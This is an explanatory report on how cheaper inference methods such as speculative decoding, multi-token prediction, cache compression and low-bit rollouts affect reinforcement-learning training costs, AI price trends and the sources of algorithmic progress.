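A smaller cache shortens each decode step. Speculative decoding reduces the number of steps. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, started from the observation that some tokens are easy enough for a much smaller model to guess. They also relied on the idle arithmetic units, which let a large model check five tokens in parallel in about the time it takes to write one. The procedure has four steps:

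1. A small model drafts the next few tokens, say four.
2. The large model processes all four in one pass and works out the probability it would have given each.
3. Going from left to right, the system accepts a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small one did. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability p/q, where p is the large model's probability and q is the small model's.
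4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the small model had underrated. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

This rule leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The small model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The small model drafts A 80% of the time, and the system accepts it with probability 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%, so A appears 60% of the time. The system replaces the rejected A drafts, which are 20% of all drafts, with B. It also keeps the 20% of drafts that were already B, so B appears 40% of the time.

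If the system accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has g tokens, each check produces on average

(1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. For a = 0.8 and g = 4, that is (1 − 0.328) ÷ 0.2, or about 3.4. The small model takes time too. If one of its steps takes 5% as long as one of the large model's, four steps add 20%, and the overall speed-up is 2.8. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on T5 XXL, without retraining it.

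In this example the large model processes five tokens for every 3.4 it keeps, so it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic. The extra work adds almost no time if the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but it slows down a server that is already using them fully. The drafting system in V4.1-Flash therefore checks fewer tokens when the servers are under heavy load. Erdil estimated that under realistic conditions, with 80% acceptance, throughput would rise by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double for Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

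Speculative decoding doesn't change a model's output distribution, so it can't make the model's answers better or worse. But the larger gain for the 405-billion-parameter model suggests that it helps most with the models that are hardest to serve.

### From drafting to a training objective

A model can also draft for itself if it has extra output layers that predict tokens further ahead. Researchers tried this in 2018 to speed up decoding. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) asked whether learning to predict several tokens would also make the model better. At every position in the training text, their models predicted the next four tokens instead of one. The loss was the sum of the errors on all four, so the shared part of the network had to represent information about later tokens as well as the next one. To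 keep the comparison fair, they removed a layer from the shared part for every output layer they added.

Researchers trained models to predict several tokens at once. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a model of the same size trained to predict one token at a time. Using the extra prediction layers to draft tokens made a 7-billion-parameter model three times as fast on code and 2.7 times as fast on ordinary text. The researchers wanted to get more learning from the same data, and described the speed as an additional benefit.

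The gain in ability did not extend to every model size and task. Predicting several tokens at once made the smallest models worse. On multiple-choice tests in ordinary language, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four slightly lowered scores. In mathematics, a model that predicted two tokens was ahead of the single-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but behind it after 500 billion. Even in programming, the advantage shrank with more training. After a trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model led by 43.1% to 40.7% on one test and was level on the other.

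DeepSeek adopted a version of the method for V3, which it trained to predict the next two tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model accepted its guess at the second token 85% to 90% of the time and generated 1.8 times as many tokens a second. DeepSeek also said the training objective made the model stronger, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's comparison didn't account for the training time the extra predictions add. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, gives both better base models and faster text generation as reasons to use the method. The model's developers trained three prediction layers with shared parameters and raised the average number of tokens accepted per check to 2.76, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

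DeepSeek later dropped multi-token prediction from its main training. V4.1-Flash learned to predict one token at a time, and the company trained a separate drafting module afterward with the rest of the model frozen. Training the drafter didn't change the model's own weights, so it cannot have improved the model's abilities. DeepSeek probably wouldn't have dropped the multi-token objective if it had a large benefit, at least at the company's scale. It kept the use of a drafter, which speeds up text generation both for customers and for rollouts.

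### Two kinds of memory saving

PagedAttention and FlashAttention both save memory without changing what a model computes, but PagedAttention came from work on serving models and FlashAttention from work on training them.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced PagedAttention in 2023 to manage the cache on servers. Serving software used to reserve one continuous stretch of memory for each conversation, large enough for the longest answer it might need. For a model that stores 328 KB per token, a reservation of 8,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB. If the conversation ends after 1,000 tokens, nearly 2.3 GB goes unused. PagedAttention divides the memory into small blocks, assigns them as the text grows, and records where each block is in a table, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. More conversations then fit on a chip, so the provider can serve them in larger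 batches. PagedAttention doesn't help with ordinary training, which keeps no cache of this kind.

FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes attention without storing the whole table of scores. When a model processes a whole text at once, each head compares every token with every other. For 32,000 tokens that makes about a billion scores, or 2 GB at 16 bits, for one head in one layer. Earlier software wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through it in pieces small enough for the faster memory beside the arithmetic units, keeping running totals for the softmax. Ainslie and colleagues summarize its benefits as lower memory use and faster training. FlashAttention also speeds up prefill, so customers benefited from a method that began in training.

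### Possible, or only affordable?

The length of text that models accept has grown along with these savings. *FengHuang* (2025) contrasts the 8,000 tokens of Grok-1, an early model from Elon Musk's xAI, with 128,000 for Qwen3 and 160,000 for DeepSeek's reasoning models. DeepSeek's V4 models accept one million, a length the company says its new attention method made practical.

The savings removed a very high price barrier to uses that were already technically possible. In the 80-layer example, an ordinary multi-head cache for a million tokens would take up 19 chips that each have 140 GB of memory. A laboratory could set aside that many chips for one important experiment, but it could hardly do so for every customer.

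A small cache also doesn't make a model good at using long texts. DeepSeek-V2 and V2.5 already had latent attention, but they scored only 31.6 and 35.4 on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. V3 has the same kind of attention and scored 48.7, so most of the improvement must have come from its greater size, its data and its training. A larger cache didn't guarantee better understanding either, since Llama 3.1 405B scored 36.1 with a cache seven times as large as V3's. Still, models have improved while their caches were compressed further. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro is better with long contexts than its earlier models, though it stores a tenth as much per token as V3.2 at full length.

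The attention design also made V4.1-Flash cheap to run as an agent, but its competence came from training. DeepSeek reports that the model performs about as well as leading closed models on several standard agent tests, but worse on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. It says the later stages of training used more and better data, tasks and rollouts, but introduced no new algorithms. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, likewise reported that early outside tests pointed to good value rather than a clear lead in ability.

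Caching an agent's history can save a lot of money, because the agent rereads it at every step. At off-peak times DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million cached input tokens, $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Suppose an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens takes 100 steps and writes 500 tokens at each. It rereads 10 million tokens, which costs $0.03 if they are cached and $1.50 if they aren't. The writing costs another $0.03, so caching cuts the bill from $1.53 to $0.06. A provider can afford to store histories for many customers only if the cache is small. DeepSeek (2026) noted when it announced the model that charges for cached tokens often make up a large share of what agents cost. Prices are imperfect evidence of cost, since a company can sell at a loss to win customers, but the cache did shrink by the amounts DeepSeek gives.

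A difference of $1.47 hardly matters for a single task worth thousands of dollars, and a laboratory that wanted to know what a long-running agent could do would have paid it. But for someone who runs the same kind of task a million times, whether for customers or to produce rollouts, the difference adds up to $1.47 million.

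## Does cheap generation make training itself better?

A laboratory that trains a model by reinforcement learning must generate millions of rollouts, so slow decoding costs it money even if it has no customers. Lowering this training cost is the most direct way cheaper serving could lead to stronger models.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the procedure as a loop:

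1. The software picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the model writes several attempts at each.
2. A checker scores every attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code.
3. The software compares each score with the others for the same task.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
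5. It copies the new weights to the chips that generate text, and the loop starts again.

A common formula for the third step is

advantage = (score − average score for the task) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two succeed and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the attempts even though generating them took just as much compute.

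In ordinary training, a developer can reuse the same text repeatedly. Here the developer has to keep generating new attempts, because the model changes with every update and an older version's attempts become a poor guide to what the current one does.

### Where the time goes

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter and training on it takes about 6, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. But decoding uses chips less efficiently than prefill does. If it is three to five times less efficient, as Erdil estimated, generation should take 50% to 63% of the time.

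Measured shares start at about that level and go much higher. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% with short answers and 58% with long reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In an early stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 37% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 23% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Those shares rose to 81% and 87% once the models had begun to write long chains of reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for programming and 91% for mathematics when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

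Some of that time is spent waiting for the slowest attempts. In one step that *EfficientRollout* describes, 99% of the attempts finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds. If the next update has to wait for every attempt, most of the chips sit idle while the last few attempts finish. Developers can reduce the waiting without making tokens cheaper, by letting training continue while slow attempts are still running. The highest shares therefore overstate how much a laboratory would gain from cheaper tokens alone.

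If generation takes a share R of each step and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (R/s + 1 − R)

If R is 70% and s is 2, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.35 + 0.30), so the same chips do 1.54 times as many steps in the same time. Even if generation took no time, the other 30% would limit the speed-up to 3.3 times.

| Share of time spent generating | Speed-up if generation is twice as fast | Limit if generation takes no time |
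|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 10 |

More training steps help only if the model learns as much from each one as before. Methods borrowed from serving can slightly change the model's answers, which is usually harmless in serving but may reduce what the model learns from each training step.

### Drafting rollouts

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them, avoids this difficulty because it leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added it to NeMo RL, Nvidia's open training software. They used it to train two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics.

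For the version with no earlier training in reasoning, drafting cut generation time from 100.0 to 56.6 seconds per step and total step time from 151.2 to 107.5 seconds, making training 1.41 times as fast. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 3% to 33% over the run, following nearly the same curve with and without drafting. For the version that could already reason, drafting made the whole step 1.35 times as fast.

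The formula gives a higher limit, a speed-up of about 1.86, based on the average of 3.32 tokens per check in the first run and assuming that drafting and checking added no time. Longer drafts reduced the speed-up, and with five drafted tokens instead of three, generation for the reasoning model was slower than with no drafting.

Drafting is also harder in training than in serving because the large model keeps changing, so a fixed drafter gets worse at predicting it. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, retrains the drafter on fresh rollouts at every step and reports that rollouts became about twice as fast and training as a whole 1.7 times as fast. By the formula, generation must have taken about 82% of training time before this change. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that used the model's own multi-token prediction layer as the drafter. This sped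 up reinforcement learning with a layer that can also improve ordinary training and speed up serving.

Using a simulator and favourable assumptions, Iso and colleagues project a speed-up of 2.5 times for a model with 235 billion parameters on 2,048 chips. When they let generation and training overlap in a real run, drafting made steps only 1.24 times as fast, because the overlap had already removed much of the delay from generation.

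### Rollouts in fewer bits

Quantization changes the model's output. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, generated rollouts in 8 bits while training in 16. This made generation 10% to 20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30% to 50% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Accuracy kept up with 16-bit rollouts only when they corrected for the difference between the 8-bit and 16-bit copies of the model. The smaller model's accuracy fell noticeably without that correction.

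*QeRL* (2025), from Nvidia and several universities, reduces the model's weights to 4 bits. It freezes these weights and uses a method called LoRA to train a small set of additional ones, about 1% as many. Rollouts were more than 1.5 times as fast as with 16-bit LoRA. Training as a whole was 1.5 times as fast with two attempts in a batch and 1.2 times as fast with eight. A smaller speedup with larger batches is expected, because the method mainly reduces the time spent reading weights, and larger batches already share each read among more attempts.

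The developers of *QeRL* also argue that rounding can make the model better. Rounding flattens the probabilities a little, so the model tries more unusual tokens and may discover better solutions. They strengthen the effect by adding random noise and then gradually reducing it. These are their average scores on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
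|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit LoRA | 35.7 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| 4-bit LoRA | 37.0 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| 4-bit LoRA with added noise | 36.4 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| 16-bit training of all weights | 37.3 | 43.3 | 46.2 |

Rounding alone raised the score by 1.3 points in the smallest model and lowered it by 0.8 in the largest. Most of the benefit at 32 billion parameters therefore came from the added noise, which a developer could also try in a 16-bit model. Training all the weights in 16 bits gave the highest score at every size. *QeRL* made it possible to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a single H100 and get good results on modest hardware, but it didn't raise the best result.

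*QATFactory* (2026) reports similar results for an 8-billion-parameter model. Using 4-bit rollouts cut generation from 37.5 to 28.3 seconds per step and made training 1.23 times as fast. The 4-bit model averaged 50.8% on five mathematics tests. A model trained in 16 bits averaged 52.1%, but fell to 48.1% when rounded to 4 bits after training. For a company that intends to serve the model in 4 bits, training with 4-bit rollouts is faster and produces a better model. A laboratory that wants the strongest model regardless of serving cost would lose 1.3 points, and would have to test whether running 23% more steps in the same time makes up the difference.

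Some developers choose 4-bit weights with both training and serving in mind. *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses them because rollouts dominate the cost of reinforcement learning and because rounding a model only for deployment may harm it. *DeepSeek-V4* also uses real 4-bit weights for rollouts, so that the model behaves in training exactly as it will for users.

Most studies measure speed more carefully than learning. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient. Only 12 were reported both to run rollouts with fewer resources and to reduce the amount of rollout work needed for learning.

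### A serving system that trains a model

The software that generates rollouts was also usually built to serve models. Many laboratories use vLLM, which the Berkeley researchers behind PagedAttention built for that purpose, or a similar program, SGLang.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much of a training system can be devoted to running this software. Beam, from the company Reflection, is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. For its reinforcement learning, Reflection configured up to 8,576 chips to generate text with SGLang and 1,920 to update the weights, so about 82% of the chips were doing the same work as a chatbot company's servers. They produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If generation had been half as fast, Reflection would have needed about 17,000 chips for generation to produce as many in the same time.

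Reflection reports that Beam kept improving as the company spent more on reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI had found the same pattern with o1, its first reasoning model, which was at the frontier when it came out in 2024. So there is good evidence that more rollouts lead to better models. Neither company has published a run with slower generation and the same budget, which would show how much of the improvement depended on serving methods. Beam is competitive with larger open models but doesn't lead the field.

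### When two copies of the model disagree

Serving software and training software compute the same formulas in different ways, and computers round after every operation. In 16 bits, adding 0.0004 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0008, and adding that to 1 rounds up to the next available number, about 1.001. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights.

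A provider can ignore such differences, but they matter in reinforcement learning because the update is calculated as if the copy of the model being trained had written the attempt. If the generating copy gives a token a higher probability than the training copy does, attempts will contain that token more often than if the training copy had written them.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing vLLM with a new rollout engine that matches the training software bit for bit, changing nothing else, on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. With vLLM, the score on AIME problems began to fall after 280 steps, from 0.293 to 0.067, while with the exact engine it kept rising, to 0.534. The exact engine loses some speed because it always adds numbers in the same order rather than the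 fastest order.

The generating and training copies give tokens nearly the same probabilities on average, but large differences on a few tokens cause most of the harm to training. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traced collapses to tokens that the generating copy gave a probability above 0.4 and the training copy gave as little as 0.01. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts in the two copies. *FlashNext-RL* attributes about 96% of the mismatch in its model to these routing differences.

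Developers have found several remedies. The teams behind Beam and Intern-S2-Preview record which experts each token used during generation and make the training copy use the same ones. Qiu and colleagues multiply each token's contribution to the update by

weight = training copy's probability ÷ generating copy's probability

and limit the result to 2. A token with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.025, so it hardly affects the update. Others discard suspicious tokens or whole attempts.

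*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that rounding is the root of the problem. It argues that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, and that lowering the learning rate on a suitable schedule fixes it. The two explanations are compatible, since a small numerical difference could be harmless until the weights start to change too quickly. In the experiment with the exact engine, removing the mismatch was enough to prevent collapse, but a different learning-rate schedule might have prevented it too.

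These problems reduce the value of a faster serving method but don't eliminate it. A run that is 1.4 times as fast is useless if it collapses halfway, and much of the engineering that prevents collapse is specific to training.

### Training data that models write

Models also generate text for other models to learn from. For Intern-S2-Preview, the developers had their previous model and other leading open models write many worked solutions, kept the correct ones, and had language models and human experts check them. Reflection trained two versions of Beam, one for reasoning and acting as an agent and one for conversation, and then merged them by distilling both into one student model. It first trained the student on text that both versions had written, which it found important for matching their performance. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts, then closed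 the remaining gap.

Generating such text can take more chip time than training on it. Erdil estimates that generating a token takes as much chip time as 6 to 10 training operations per parameter, while training on that token takes 6. A developer who keeps one solution in four generates four tokens for each one used, so generation takes about four to seven times as much chip time as training if the model writing the text is the same size as the one being trained. Halving the chip time for generation would then cut total chip time by 40% to 43%.

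This is a calculation from typical efficiencies, and it depends on how many solutions the developer throws away. It doesn't measure how much the generated text improves the final model. The evidence for that is mostly developers' own accounts of what worked.

### More training or longer answers?

Cheap tokens can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer. Researchers disagree about how much of recent progress comes from longer answers and how much from training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Denain replied to him in Epoch AI's exchange on the subject.

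Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot its accuracy on AIME problems against the amount of reinforcement learning and against the computation spent on each answer. By his reading, 100 times as much computation per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training curve is therefore about half as steep, so gaining the same 60 points through training would take four tenfold increases in computation instead of two, or 10,000 times as much. Comparisons of o1 with o3, and of o3 with GPT-5, seemed broadly consistent with that.

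The 10,000-fold figure depends heavily on how one reads the charts. Each tenfold increase in computation added 30 points when used for inference and 16.5 when used for training, slightly more than half as much. At exactly those rates, training would need about 4,300 times as much computation rather than 10,000.

Denain had further doubts, partly because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and there were only a few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one, although with much less computation than o1 used. If OpenAI's training curve became twice as steep, the figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. Denain thought such progress was likely, because reinforcement learning had been a small part of o1's training cost and OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient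 at first.

Denain agreed with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, spending more on thinking is often more efficient than spending more on reinforcement learning. But Ord emphasised that long reasoning costs money every time the model is used, whereas the cost of training is spread over all users. Denain replied that the price of any given level of ability falls fast. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of roughly 3, or about 5 when annualised. At the fastest rate Denain considered, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

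Only part of that fall comes from cheaper serving. GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens because it was a better model, and developers also train models to be concise. Intern-S2-Preview's developers rewarded shorter correct answers more than longer ones once the model had largely mastered a problem. Its answers became much shorter, and its scores stayed similar.

On Ord's reading, cheap inference helps most at answer time. If a company halves the cost of a token and lets its model write twice as much, accuracy rises by about 9 points in the middle of the o1 chart. Doubling the amount of reinforcement learning adds about 5 points, and increasing it by a factor of 1.54, as in the earlier example, adds about 3. If Denain is right that the training curve can become twice as steep, those 3 points become 6, so cheaper rollouts improve the model itself more. Denain's argument about falling prices mostly concerns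 the access effect, because it is about how soon people can afford what a model can already do.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether higher spending per task is a burden. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to a person's hasn't changed. Only a rise in that ratio brings the model closer to being too expensive to use. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 came from handling larger tasks at a similar ratio. The distinction is useful, but the post's charts illustrate it with invented data, so the claim about 2025 is a plausible guess rather than a measurement.

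### Agents in the laboratory

Laboratories also run their models as agents that write code, start experiments and monitor training runs. If these agents speed up research, cheaper tokens improve future models because laboratories can afford more agent work.

OpenAI's researchers have quickly increased their use of agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

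The cost of tokens matters even to a rich company when its researchers use agents heavily. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some of OpenAI's researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, the bill for 250 working days would be $5.75 million. Halving the cost of generation would halve that bill or buy twice as much agent work for the same money.

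OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, and that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. But it expects overall progress to lag behind those measures, because research has many other bottlenecks. Experiments need chips, for instance, and people still decide which results to pursue. According to Udinmwen, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the kind of work that makes models cheaper to run.

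In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computation and investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

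OpenAI's figures mainly measure how much agents do, while Google's index measures how good the resulting models are. Agents could produce far more code and experiments without visibly changing the index if the extra experiments are less useful or have to wait for chips. There is strong evidence that cheap generation allows more research activity, but so far little evidence that this activity has produced better models sooner.

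## How much of AI progress can efficiency work of this kind explain?

The value of a method that makes training 1.4 times as fast depends on how fast everything else is improving. The price of a given level of performance can fall quickly while the best performance rises slowly, or the reverse. Most published figures measure the fall in price, which is the access effect.

### The falling price of a fixed score

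*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that it fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). The cost fell fastest just after a score was first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

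In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, an OpenAI model answered 75% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, at an average cost of 30 cents each. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. They call the earlier model o3, but they date its release to January 31, 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so they probably mean o3-mini. The size of the drop also depends on the date chosen, because OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, 2026 (Willison, 2026).

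Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate efficiency from competition. For April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted this formula:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

Here logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. The constant c measures how fast the cost of reaching a given score changes. The main results cover only best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

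The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on practice problems for the AIME. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, so its margin of error is wide enough to include no change.

Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. For the best-value open models, the cost fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the AIME problems. Chips of equal performance get about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43, and dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this remaining factor of about 3 to algorithms, in which they include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. When they included every open model, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone would explain, so the factor of 3 does not apply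 to typical models.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. It used 21,024 list prices and estimates of each model's capability to build a hedonic index, which tracks the monthly change in price per token for models of equal capability. The index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with all of the fall in 2025. Other ways of handling errors in the capability estimates and choosing the benchmarks gave falls of 29% to 59% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that its hedonic index fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026.

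An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, was far higher and varied widely with the level of performance.

| Study | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token for a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
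| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price at equal capability, whole market | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at equal capability, whole market | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4) |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each study follows. Suppose a new model matches the score of last year's best model at a tenth of the price. A study that tracks the cheapest model with that score records a tenfold fall. A hedonic index falls less, because it averages the new model with everything else on sale, and most of those prices haven't changed. The results also depend on whether a study measures the price per token or per answer. A model that needs fewer tokens makes an answer cheaper even at the same price per token, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath.

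These differences may not explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above two fixed levels of capability, and it fell by only 37% and 57% a year. An index of the price per completed task would be a better test, but Zhu's data don't show whether that price fell or rose. They use token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month and include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

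Both hedonic studies found that capability gets cheaper because new models arrive. Models already on sale fell in price by about 7% a year in Zhu's data and 14% in the other study's. A provider that learns to serve an existing model at half the cost doesn't have to charge less for it, so posted prices don't always reflect such savings. The savings that reach customers seem to come mainly through new models, which also benefit from better training, so it is hard to say how much of a price fall comes from serving methods.

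### The rising price of the best score

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. Both can happen at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Some progress therefore reflects higher spending on each answer. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose with and without holding cost constant. Among best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, enough to take a model from 50% to 79%. At constant cost, they rose by 0.68 logits a year, enough to take a model from 50% to 66%. About half of the progress was therefore associated with higher spending. That share was about 15% for the AIME problems and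 19% for SWE-bench Verified.

The GPQA Diamond result is less certain for the strongest models. Among the seven models that set records on the test, scores rose by 1.00 logits a year whether or not the calculation held cost constant. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but record-setting models are the relevant ones for a question about the best performance.

Cheaper serving, better training, better data and cheaper chips all contribute to the progress that remains when cost is held constant. If the estimate for best-value models is right, together they account for about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, and cheaper serving accounts for part of that half.

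### Dense and sparse models at the same price

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the price and performance of open dense and mixture-of-experts models, as of November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the best-value group at moderate and high cost, especially where error rates were low. Dense models were better value at the lowest accuracy levels, but none had an error rate much below 40%. The researchers suggest that experts stop being useful below a certain size, and that in small models the overhead of routing tokens outweighs the savings.

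But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have had better data and training, so Gundlach and colleagues don't claim that the design caused the difference. The Microsoft experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same 300 billion tokens is better evidence for the design itself, though it used much weaker models than those on sale in 2025.

### Where training efficiency came from

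Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time to see how much it matters. They varied five parts of a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, including how it represents the order of tokens and how training adjusts the weights. Most changes reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called an LSTM, gave a predicted reduction by a factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured a factor of only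 7.9 when they tested the changes together. Because improvements overlap, multiplying the gains that developers report for separate methods can greatly overstate the total.

A gain of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some inventions help more as training budgets grow, so they trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

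loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the number of training operations, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the error that no model could remove. The fitted exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much computation cuts the removable error by 19% in a Transformer and 14% in an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to bring the removable error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

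They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

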